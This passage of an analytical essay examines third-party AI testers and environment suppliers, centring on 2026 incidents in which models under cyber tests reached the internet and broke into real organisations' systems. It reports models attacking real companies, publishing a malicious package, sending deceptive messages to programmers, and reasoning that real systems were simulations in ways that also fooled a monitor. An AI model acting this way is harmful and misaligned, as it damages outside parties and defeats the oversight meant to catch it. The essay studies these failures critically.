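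The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants, and each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the re-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at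 the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors.

The experiment gives strong reason to worry when a lab chooses and pays its own tester, but it is a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI. The staff of a company like Apollo took up the work because they fear catastrophe, and a false report would damage the company's reputation across the field. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment pool and how much from the threat of a re-check. METR's experience suggests that removing payment alone would leave some pressure on testers, since a lab would still control access.

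Random assignment would be difficult with so few testers. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke from a chimney. But if only one organisation is really good at testing for deception, and only one other at testing for cyberattacks, there is no group of qualified testers to choose from at random for either job.

AI testing also lacks an agreed standard like the legal limit for particulates. METR has not claimed to audit labs, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* points out that it had earlier described its tests as informal pilots. Without a standard, a tester can please a customer without writing anything false. A model that can break into a network in 2% of attempts will usually fail every time in eight attempts, but will probably succeed at least once in 64. If all eight fail, a tester who stops there can honestly report that the model never got in. A Gujarat-style re-check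 would compare the reported number with a new measurement, but the problem here is that the tester made too few attempts.

The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator. Plants had reason to clean up because the audits went to an authority that could punish them. A lab that receives an accurate but alarming report often faces no comparable authority and may decide for itself whether to delay a release.

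A central pool that pays for testing would also leave out much of the money that labs pay suppliers. Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from testing a lab's models and $2 million from selling training environments to the same lab. If the pool pays the testing fee, the supplier no longer risks losing the $100,000 by reporting something unwelcome, but it still risks losing the $2 million.

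## What do the 2026 testing incidents show about commercial testers?

In 2026, AI models that Irregular was testing for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got onto the open internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular had meant to seal the tests off, and Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models' instructions ruled out internet access. The incidents bear on the worries about paid testers, but testers with no customers had similar accidents that same summer.

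Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023, and it has about 50 staff. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that it raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Nevo said that besides testing models, the company works with governments and helps labs train their models to be safer.

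According to The Indian Express, Irregular gives each model a simulated target to attack and, when the task is impossible, scores the techniques the model tries. For these tests, the labs usually switch off their filters against cyberattacks to learn what the model could do without them. When Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the models sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a tool for attackers.

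### Four labs and one supplier

Anthropic found the faults because of an accident involving OpenAI, which disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations.

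The most serious intrusion involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third intrusion, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

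Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that something similar had happened in its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a model had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed the next day that its Muse Spark model had breached another company. Google did not disclose its incidents until September 18. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes press reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real.

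Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low because the AI agent it used to search the transcripts missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cyberattacks. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as bad as the four already known.

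Anthropic attributes all four cases to one unnamed evaluation partner, which SecurityWeek identifies as Irregular. So at least one of Irregular's tests had an open internet connection in January, and nobody noticed the problem until late July. No other lab seems to have published a search on this scale, and OpenAI's account relied partly on Irregular's own investigation. If Anthropic could miss a case while looking hard for one, the other labs' figures may be too low as well.

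### Irregular's explanation

In August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which attributes all the disclosures to "the same underlying issue". It traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says Irregular fixed it before the first disclosure. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked it, but missed a little-known website that already used it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real site.

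Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It argues that they were hard to spot because a model in a cyber test is supposed to act like an attacker, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything it does.

Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, so real intrusions can become likely over several releases even at a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and each release involves 5,000 independent simulations, the chance of at least one real intrusion is about 22% per release and about 92% over ten releases. A tester working at this scale should expect rare accidents and plan for them.

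Readers also can't calculate the number of incidents from the rate, because Irregular didn't publish the number of simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company never gave a total and used words like "a handful" instead. Adding up the labs' figures doesn't give a total either. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same website, so two labs may be counting the same victim.

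Irregular's claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different one. An invented company name that turned out to be real can explain why models attacked the company with that name, but not the malicious package or the intrusion at a company that the research model found by searching. Better checks on invented names would not have prevented those two incidents. All three involved an open internet connection, so Irregular may be right that they share one underlying issue but wrong that they came from one scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection, telling The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one.

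Woodward also complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in the report. It has no dates for the repairs and names nobody responsible for them. The Record itself faulted Irregular for not saying whether the victims had been told, but that seems unfair because Irregular writes in the report that it made sure they were.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber tests securely, including when to allow internet access, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. Lahav gave the latest explanation at a conference in November. Bloomberg reports that he blamed human error and time pressure, said the barriers around the tests "were not set up as they were intended", and called the fix very straightforward. He has given few technical details. Anthropic had described the cause as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but neither company has publicly explained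 who misunderstood what.

It was also unclear in August whether police or regulators were investigating, or whether any victims were considering legal action. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs that month. In a letter dated September 2, he called the company's answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

### Who decided when the public would learn?

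Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its August report until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. But Google had not yet done so. Later in the report, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures.

Irregular had already declined once to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that a spokesperson declined to answer because the investigation was still going on. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) later reported that Irregular confirmed it had told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular therefore very probably knew about Google's incidents when the spokesperson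 declined to answer.

Google also knew about its three intrusions but decided they didn't warrant public disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time. It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal got in touch, 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure. Readers of Irregular's August report would reasonably have thought that three labs were involved.

Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a security company that reveals its customers' secrets will soon lose those customers. But this is the conflict of interest that critics expected. Irregular could keep the public from learning about Google's part in the incidents just by waiting for Google to disclose it, which Google would have preferred not to do.

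Labs and other operators are often slow to disclose such incidents, though. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that in 59 public cases of AI agents doing unintended harm, examined by the security company Manifold Security, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Google took longer than the median, at least 110 days from its May incidents, but it could have kept quiet just as long about a test it had run itself.

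### Accidents without a supplier

The Hugging Face breach began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, with no outside supplier. OpenAI says the test environment was highly isolated, with a connection allowed only for installing software. The models broke out and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems. Based on a later OpenAI presentation, Willison suspects the lab was training the models at the time, not just testing them, though he admits he knows little about how such training works in practice.

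The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own accident from July 25 to 28. It deliberately gave agents internet access so they could find tools as a human attacker would. In 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Most involved Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent sent real programmers deceptive messages to try to get them to accept malicious code, but they refused. The institute believes nobody was harmed.

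| | Irregular's tests | OpenAI's own test | The UK institute's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | A supplier, for four labs | The lab | A government body |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Restricted, but the models broke out | Open on purpose |
| Result | Intrusions at several organisations | Intrusion at Hugging Face | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known harm |
| First public account | Anthropic, July 30 | Hugging Face, July 16 | The institute, August 4 |

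Other incidents that Willison lists also involved no commercial tester, which shows that other organisations can lose control of agents too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

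In the tests by Irregular, OpenAI and the UK institute, very capable models ran without their usual filters, and the barriers or monitoring around them were inadequate. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems it could attack. The UK institute's test gives some reason to doubt this, because its instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several that they couldn't, and the agents still targeted outsiders. The agents had no rules for using the internet connection, though, and the institute thinks this may have contributed.

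Irregular made a more elementary mistake than OpenAI. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that making sure a model can't reach the internet is a matter of basic control. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, was more sympathetic, saying that a company could follow every best practice and still feel it needed new ones. His point fits the Hugging Face breach better, since OpenAI had restricted the connection and the models got out anyway. Irregular could have checked for internet access by trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the test began.

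The UK institute also caught its problem much sooner. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days into the evaluation, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A week later the institute published a technical report with the models' names, the number of incidents and the detection times, and promised an independent review. Its job was easier because it had 122 attempts to check instead of many thousands, but it also had no customers waiting to make their own announcements.

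### What was different about a supplier

The clearest difference from in-house testing is that Irregular's mistake affected models from four competing labs. When a lab misconfigures its own test, the damage is usually limited to its own models. Constantin argues that the incidents looked like four companies each losing control of a model, but were largely caused by one supplier's badly configured test.

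A supplier that works with several labs can also warn one about a problem found at another. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which had found the problem only because it went looking. If each lab had built its own test with a similar fault, OpenAI might still not know about the fault in its test.

Using an outside company also adds a handover where mistakes can happen. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that there was no internet connection, but the environment Irregular had built included one. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* observes that customers and testers usually agree on targets, credentials and conditions for stopping, while assuming that the environment works as they both think it does. Teams inside one lab can also misunderstand each other, but they can at least inspect the machines.

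Irregular also has short deadlines, usually 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Anthropic's seven problem runs each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even if a 34-hour run starts immediately, the tester has only 14 to 38 hours left to review it before the results are due, and may have thousands of other runs to review. Asking for another week may annoy a customer that has a release date to meet.

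Time pressure is only part of the explanation. It may explain why nobody noticed the January intrusion that week, but the records still existed in February. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It had no commercial reason to protect Irregular and a strong interest in knowing what its models were doing, but apparently nobody was responsible for going back over the records, and it didn't look until OpenAI's accident prompted it to.

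Nevo told Globes in September that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. If he is right, customers did little to penalise a tester whose fault had let models break into other people's systems. The labs may have decided that the fault was easy to fix and that they would struggle to replace Irregular's expertise. That would support Andon Labs' view that suppliers in this field have more leverage than critics think.

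### What the accidents revealed about the models

At first, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude's instructions ruled out internet access, and in its written reasoning Claude kept treating the real systems as part of an exercise. In September, after a closer look, Anthropic decided it had taken this reasoning too much at face value.

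Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue, and that it was reckless.

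The research model stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, but this was partly luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that it wasn't authorised to.

Mythos 5 behaved worse when it mistook real situations for tests, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better in tests. Spending much of its training in simulated offices could lead a model to expect another simulation, but Anthropic didn't find that Mythos 5's training had directly encouraged the habit. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding more alignment environments to the training reduced it on a test that the lab had kept separate. This is some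 support for safety-themed environments, though it doesn't show that a supplier's product would have the same effect.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in it about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply on the real internet. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

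Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour and agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. METR's findings don't seem to be public yet. METR did publish a report on Anthropic in November, but that is a separate study of how AI speeds up the lab's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

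Irregular deserves some credit for this knowledge, since it built the long, realistic scenarios that drew out the behaviour. But the behaviour had real victims only because of a mistake, and Anthropic found the intrusions and worked out what they meant. Irregular had played them down in its own report. It argued that the breached website was easy to exploit, so the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about "the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". That is a reasonable judgement of the models' hacking skill, but Anthropic judged their behaviour more harshly a few weeks later. Irregular tests for four rival labs, so it has little to gain from announcing that one of them has a more reckless model than the others.

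A person familiar with the matter told Semafor in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. Lahav and the UK institute both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to measure what some models can do, because real attackers use the internet. While access is off, Irregular's tests are less likely to harm people outside the test, but they may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker who is online.

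## How could these companies make frontier development riskier?

Critics of the trade worry more about products that work as intended than about failures like Irregular's tests, which harmed outsiders. Good environments could bring dangerous models sooner and help labs that are behind catch up with the leaders. Well-behaved models and a respected tester's name could make a lab look safer than it is. Some people who build and sell these products might otherwise have done safety research.

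### Mechanize and the pace of progress

A lab that trains a model by reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as computing power. Barber and Denain argue that a lab that spends more on computing power risks wasting much of it without enough varied, high-quality tasks. They call the creation of tasks and environments a "key bottleneck" for scaling capabilities, though this view is not necessarily Epoch AI's. One founder told them that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the quality customers wanted. If that is common, labs want more good tasks than they can get, and a company that supplies them speeds the labs up.

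OpenAI's recent history suggests that this kind of training can matter a lot. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training on top of that model. OpenAI's experience isn't typical, because Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also gained a lot from improving their base models.

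Mechanize is the main example in this dispute because it openly wants to speed up automation. Its founders are Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all formerly of Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, which quotes Besiroglu as saying "Our goal is to fully automate work." He also apologised for Epoch's secrecy over FrontierMath. When it launched in April 2025, Mechanize promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would enable "the full automation of the economy". It started with software engineering. In a job advert, *Junior Software Engineer* (2026), Mechanize says it sells to "the leading AI labs" but doesn't name them.

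Google then took much of the team. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that the two companies were discussing around $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and the right to hire some of its experts. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million earlier in the year. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) put its staff at only about 35.

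The deal was complete by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved there too. They mainly work on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on large amounts of text and its final training for particular work. The final price doesn't seem to be public. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, but several people who built its environments now help build Google's models directly.

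Mechanize defended its aims in the essay *The future of AI is already written*. The company's founders argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. On this view, a company that refuses to build agents that replace whole jobs can't stop others from building them. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer technology by choosing to develop some kinds before others. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility of coordination. Humanity coordinates badly now, but Kulveit thinks it may improve and could then choose its path.

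The critics' main concern is timing, which matters even if the founders are right about the order. A technology that is certain to arrive may still arrive two years sooner than it needed to, and safety researchers could have used that time. The founders' defence works against this concern only if someone else would have built much the same environments at about the same time.

### Would labs get the same environments anyway?

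Kidd argued that a small startup adds little to the effort the whole economy already puts into capabilities. This argument is strongest if labs could easily replace what the startup sells.

Scale AI's decline supports his argument. Scale had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, but labs mostly stopped buying from it after its deal with Meta. Some work had already been moving to Surge and other rivals, and dozens of new companies soon offered environments. SemiAnalysis describes major capability gains afterward. If labs could replace their largest data supplier that easily, they could probably manage without a 20-person company that builds copies of websites.

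Labs also have sources other than suppliers. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human-made training data, and xAI has hired people for this from the start. Barber and Denain also mention labs' partnerships with software companies, including Anthropic's with Benchling for biology work and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. They think the software companies probably often help create tasks or environments for such projects, though the details are private.

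Building environments is also becoming easier. *Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft Research report, describes recent automated systems that produce hundreds of environments and thousands of tasks that a program can check. The blogger andersonbcdefg has added game environments to an open-source collection with Claude's help, and expects unemployed programmers and copies of Claude to crowd into the business. The blogger argues that once a model has learned a skill, it can produce practice material for that skill almost for free, so the environment that first taught the skill loses its value.

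But easy copies can't replace hard tasks with sound graders. One founder told Barber and Denain that suppliers can find experts fairly easily, but that managing them and controlling quality is difficult. Google's interest in Mechanize is further evidence that good work is scarce. Google has many excellent programmers who could have built coding environments, yet it was willing to discuss paying $1.5 billion for access to a small company's technology and some of its staff. The price may partly reflect fierce competition for engineers, but Google probably wouldn't consider paying that much for something it could quickly replace.

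Building environments in-house also takes time and engineers. If a supplier can deliver an environment in two months and a lab would need five, the lab either waits three more months or takes engineers off another project. The delay to a whole model would usually be much shorter, since one environment is a small part of its training. So the claim that labs would build the same things themselves is stronger for ordinary website copies than for difficult tasks that few people can make well.

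### Environments for AI research

A model that gets better at designing and running training experiments could greatly help a lab build its next model, which could then speed up work on the one after that. Getting better at accounting does little to help with this. A small contribution to AI research could therefore do more to hasten dangerous systems than a large contribution to office work.

In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, a model might find a way to cut a 60-minute training run to 54 minutes, so the lab could do about 11% more training in the same time. The method may not work on the lab's large models, but a model that has practised finding speedups may find others that do.

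SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is aiming for autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Anthropic projects that in 2027, systems like Claude will be able to find breakthroughs on their own that would otherwise take years.

Outside suppliers probably play a smaller part in automating AI research than in automating office work, because labs already employ the research experts and have more to keep secret. A lab that ordered research tasks from a supplier would reveal which parts of its work it hoped to automate. The environments that could speed up AI development most may therefore be the ones labs least need to buy.

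Environments that train models for ordinary coding could also contribute to AI research, because much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed. A model that can finish a long programming project for a bank can probably also build tools for the people training its successor. At its launch, Mechanize bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary labour and not from "geniuses in a data center". If that is right, a company that trains models for everyday jobs might contribute little to AI research, but Mechanize started with software engineering.

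Research environments can give useful warnings too. If a tester finds that a model can now do a week of a researcher's work unaided, the lab and the public learn that progress may be about to speed up. But as with other tests, a lab that gets the tasks and graders can also use them for training.

### Helping other labs catch up

When labs trained mainly on internet text, they could all use much the same material, but a lab can train only on the private environments it buys or builds. A supplier that sells good coding tasks to both a leading lab and a weaker one is likely to narrow the gap between them.

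Suppliers could make development riskier by helping rivals catch up, even if the leading lab's model gets no better. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend three months on extra safety tests before a release. It would finish with a three-month lead. If a supplier's tasks bring the rival four months closer, the leader is only two months ahead, and the same tests would leave it a month behind. Its managers would then be under pressure to shorten the tests.

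Google's deal with Mechanize looks like an attempt to catch up. SiliconANGLE reports that people generally considered Google's coding agents worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, writes that engineers partly blamed recent departures on frustration at falling behind on coding benchmarks. But Google still had chips, a cloud business and a huge number of users, and good coding tasks are worth more to a lab with enough computing power to train on them. According to Sina, it was too early in September to tell whether the new staff would solve the problems that had delayed Google's Gemini Pro model.

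The licence Google discussed was non-exclusive, so Mechanize could have sold the same technology to others. Exclusive contracts limit this spread, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic often signs them with new companies. Exclusivity is expensive, so a lab will pay to keep a product from its rivals only if it values the product highly.

An exclusive contract can't stop a supplier's staff from learning from the work. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic requires suppliers to work within particular software frameworks in most fields. An engineer who has seen which tasks Anthropic accepts can design better ones for the next customer without copying any files. The labs that left Scale AI to keep Meta from seeing their requests evidently took this risk seriously, but their leaving doesn't show how often information passes between labs through a supplier.

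Sales abroad raise the same concern between countries. SemiAnalysis thinks Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and believes access to such environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. It does not test this, for example by comparing models trained with and without Surge's products. Surge is also a large, general data company that did not come out of the safety field, but a small safety-adjacent supplier selling coding environments to the same labs could have a similar, smaller effect.

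Refusing Chinese customers might not achieve much for long. Chinese investors are trying to set up local companies that would sell similar data more cheaply, and anyone can download the open environments. Chinese labs are also short of computing power, and a lab that can't spare any gains little from having more tasks. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2026 that Qwen, Alibaba's group of models, got only about 5% as much computing power for later training as for its initial training on text. SemiAnalysis expects successful Chinese suppliers to greatly speed up the shift towards reinforcement learning if the labs have enough computing power.

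Selling to many labs can also improve safety. An exclusive contract does harm if it keeps other labs from using a good environment for training honesty, but an exclusive contract for coding tasks might slow a race between labs.

### Better manners and fewer warnings

The LessWrong commenter who defended safety-themed environments thought their main drawback was that they might make labs look more competent and less dangerous than they are. The environments might also prevent some warning shots, which are accidents serious enough to alarm people but not catastrophic. If the public sees polite agents and few accidents, it may conclude that the safety problem has been solved.

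Suppose a lab's agents do a million jobs in a year, and each job has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that becomes public. The lab can expect about ten such accidents. If training cuts the chance to 1 in a million, the lab can expect one, and it has about a 37% chance of having none. Now suppose the model would turn against its developers only if it became much more powerful. Training that removed ordinary carelessness wouldn't necessarily change this, and a year without public accidents would be just as likely for this model as for a trustworthy one. People might find such a year reassuring even though it would give the public no evidence about the most important danger.

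The commenter replied that labs care about their image and will build the environments that improve it most, with or without help from safety-minded suppliers. The commenter also thought ordinary methods, applied well, were more likely than not to work, so refusing to make simple improvements in order to make labs look worse seemed a poor strategy.

The commenter also argued that people would learn more from the warnings that remained. If an agent deletes a customer's database and the lab has never trained against such behaviour, it can promise to do so and perhaps cite research showing that this would have prevented the accident. That answer is persuasive, so public concern may fade. The same promise is much less convincing if the lab had already done the training, and people would have better reason to suspect a deeper problem.

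The 2026 incidents give this reply some support. Anthropic found afterwards that more alignment training reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning. If Anthropic had already done that training in full, a break-in would have revealed more about the limits of its methods.

But the same events show why the number of warnings matters too. Without OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face, the fault in Irregular's tests might have stayed hidden for months longer. A rare, informative warning is useful only if somebody notices it in time to act. As models become more powerful, the next warning is less likely to be a small one.

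A tester's name can also give people too much confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, and that a reputable tester would detect it half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tester finds nothing, the chance that the model has the tendency is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.053

The test has nearly halved the risk people should assign to the model, so it was worth doing, but a 5% chance of a dangerous tendency is still considerable. Testing doesn't make a lab more reckless if it would have released the model anyway. Testing does harm if managers drop other precautions, or officials decide not to ask questions, because they think the clean result means the danger is close to zero. A more famous tester could make this mistake more common even if its tests were no better.

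### Safety researchers who become suppliers

Work for a supplier can also take people away from safety research, and some of them may not return. A clear example would be a researcher who joined a supplier to reduce risk and ended up selling office tasks. Besiroglu may not be a good example, because his aims make it doubtful that he would have chosen safety research instead. He co-founded Epoch AI, then founded Mechanize, which hopes to automate all work, and was at Google DeepMind about 16 months after Mechanize launched.

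Because the safety field is small, losing a few people could matter. Imagine that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and that a new supplier hires 20 people, five of them from safety research. If its products only improve capabilities, the capabilities workforce grows by 0.2% and the safety workforce shrinks by 0.5%.

One argument for training programmes such as MATS is that they can raise the proportion of safety workers even if half their trainees go into capabilities. Using the same invented numbers, if a programme sent 500 newcomers into each kind of work, capability workers would outnumber safety workers by 7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. A supplier could have a similar effect if it hired people from outside the field and some of them later moved into safety. But headcounts don't measure what people achieve, and one excellent safety researcher may be harder to replace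 than several programmers.

Most of a supplier's staff probably don't come from safety research. Mechanize advertised for people who could write Python and didn't require experience in machine learning or AI. A founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at writing prompts matter more than machine-learning expertise when creating tasks. The loss to safety research therefore probably comes mainly from founders and the few senior people who design the company's first products. Nobody seems to have counted these people or established what they would otherwise be doing.

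The defender of safety-themed environments partly agreed with the critics here, and would rather have people who understand the field deeply advise environment projects than build the products. But labs need some of this work done, and if no ordinary engineers build an honesty environment, a safety researcher at a lab may have to spend months on it. A supplier that hires engineers from outside the field and asks a safety expert for a few days of advice could free that researcher for harder work.

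### How much sooner could one supplier bring powerful AI?

A rough calculation makes Kidd's argument about small companies easier to examine. The numbers below are illustrative guesses. The calculation estimates how much further ahead AI development would be after a given period because of one supplier:

months gained = supplier's share of environments × environments' share of progress × fraction not replaced × period

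The supplier's share is its fraction of all the useful environments that labs train on, including those labs build themselves. Environments' share of progress is the fraction of model improvement that would disappear without environments. The fraction not replaced is the part of the supplier's contribution that labs wouldn't have got from a rival or their own staff.

Suppose a small supplier provides 2% of environments, environments account for 20% of progress, and labs could replace all but 20% of what the supplier provides. Over 36 months, the gain is

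0.02 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 36 = 0.029 months

This is about 21 hours. If these inputs are roughly right, Kidd's view is reasonable for a typical small company, at least on speed.

A leading supplier would have a larger effect. If it provided 10% of environments and labs couldn't replace half of its contribution, it would bring progress forward by 0.36 months, or about 11 days.

Research environments need a different calculation because their effects can build on one another. The leading supplier in the last example makes progress 1% faster throughout the three years. Suppose a supplier of research environments also makes progress 1% faster in the first year, but the better models that result raise this to 2% in the second year and 4% in the third. The gain is then

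12 × (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) = 0.84 months

This is about 26 days. The yearly doubling is an assumption. If research runs into other limits, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, the effect might not grow at all.

The calculation can also mislead when founders apply it to one company at a time. Twenty-five small suppliers like the first would together provide half of all environments. Adding up their separate effects gives 0.72 months. But each supplier's effect looks small partly because the other 24 could replace it. If all 25 closed, labs would have to build everything themselves and might fail to replace half of it. The combined effect would then be

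0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 36 = 1.8 months

So each founder could truthfully say that closing their company would delay powerful AI by less than a day, even though the companies together brought it almost two months closer.

| Illustrative case | Supplier's share | Environments' share of progress | Not replaced | Months gained over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small supplier | 2% | 20% | 20% | 0.029 |
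| One leading supplier | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Twenty-five small suppliers together | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1.8 |

The period is a choice, and nobody has published a measurement of any of the other inputs. Revenue gives only a rough idea of a supplier's share. Fleet's annualised revenue of about $60 million is about 6% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending. Fleet's share of all environments could be much lower, because other labs buy environments too and revenue figures leave out what labs build themselves. Some of Fleet's early revenue also came from financial and insurance companies, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

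The share of progress that comes from environments is even harder to estimate. OpenAI's 18 months of gains on one base model show the value of later training as a whole, but that training also used more computing power and probably better methods. A lab could isolate the effect of environments by training copies of one model with the same amount of computing but different numbers of tasks. Scale AI's loss of customers suggests that the fraction not replaced is low for general training data, while Google's interest in Mechanize suggests it is higher for the best coding work.

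Errors in these guesses multiply, so if each of the three unmeasured inputs in the first example could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from about 47 minutes to 24 days.

The lost time also has to be converted into risk. If losing a month of preparation raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the 0.029 months lost because of the small supplier would raise it by about 3 in 100,000. A product that lowered the chance by more than this would make up for the lost time, but not for any false reassurance it caused or for the research its makers would otherwise have done.

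## What choices or rules would make these companies more useful for safety?

A founder who refuses to build ordinary website copies gives up income and changes very little, because labs can easily get them elsewhere. It matters more to refuse products that labs would struggle to replace, such as the hardest coding tasks, or products whose effects build on one another, such as environments for AI research. A founder can also choose who gets a product, for example by selling an honesty test to every lab but a coding environment to only one.

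### Testing a customer and training its models

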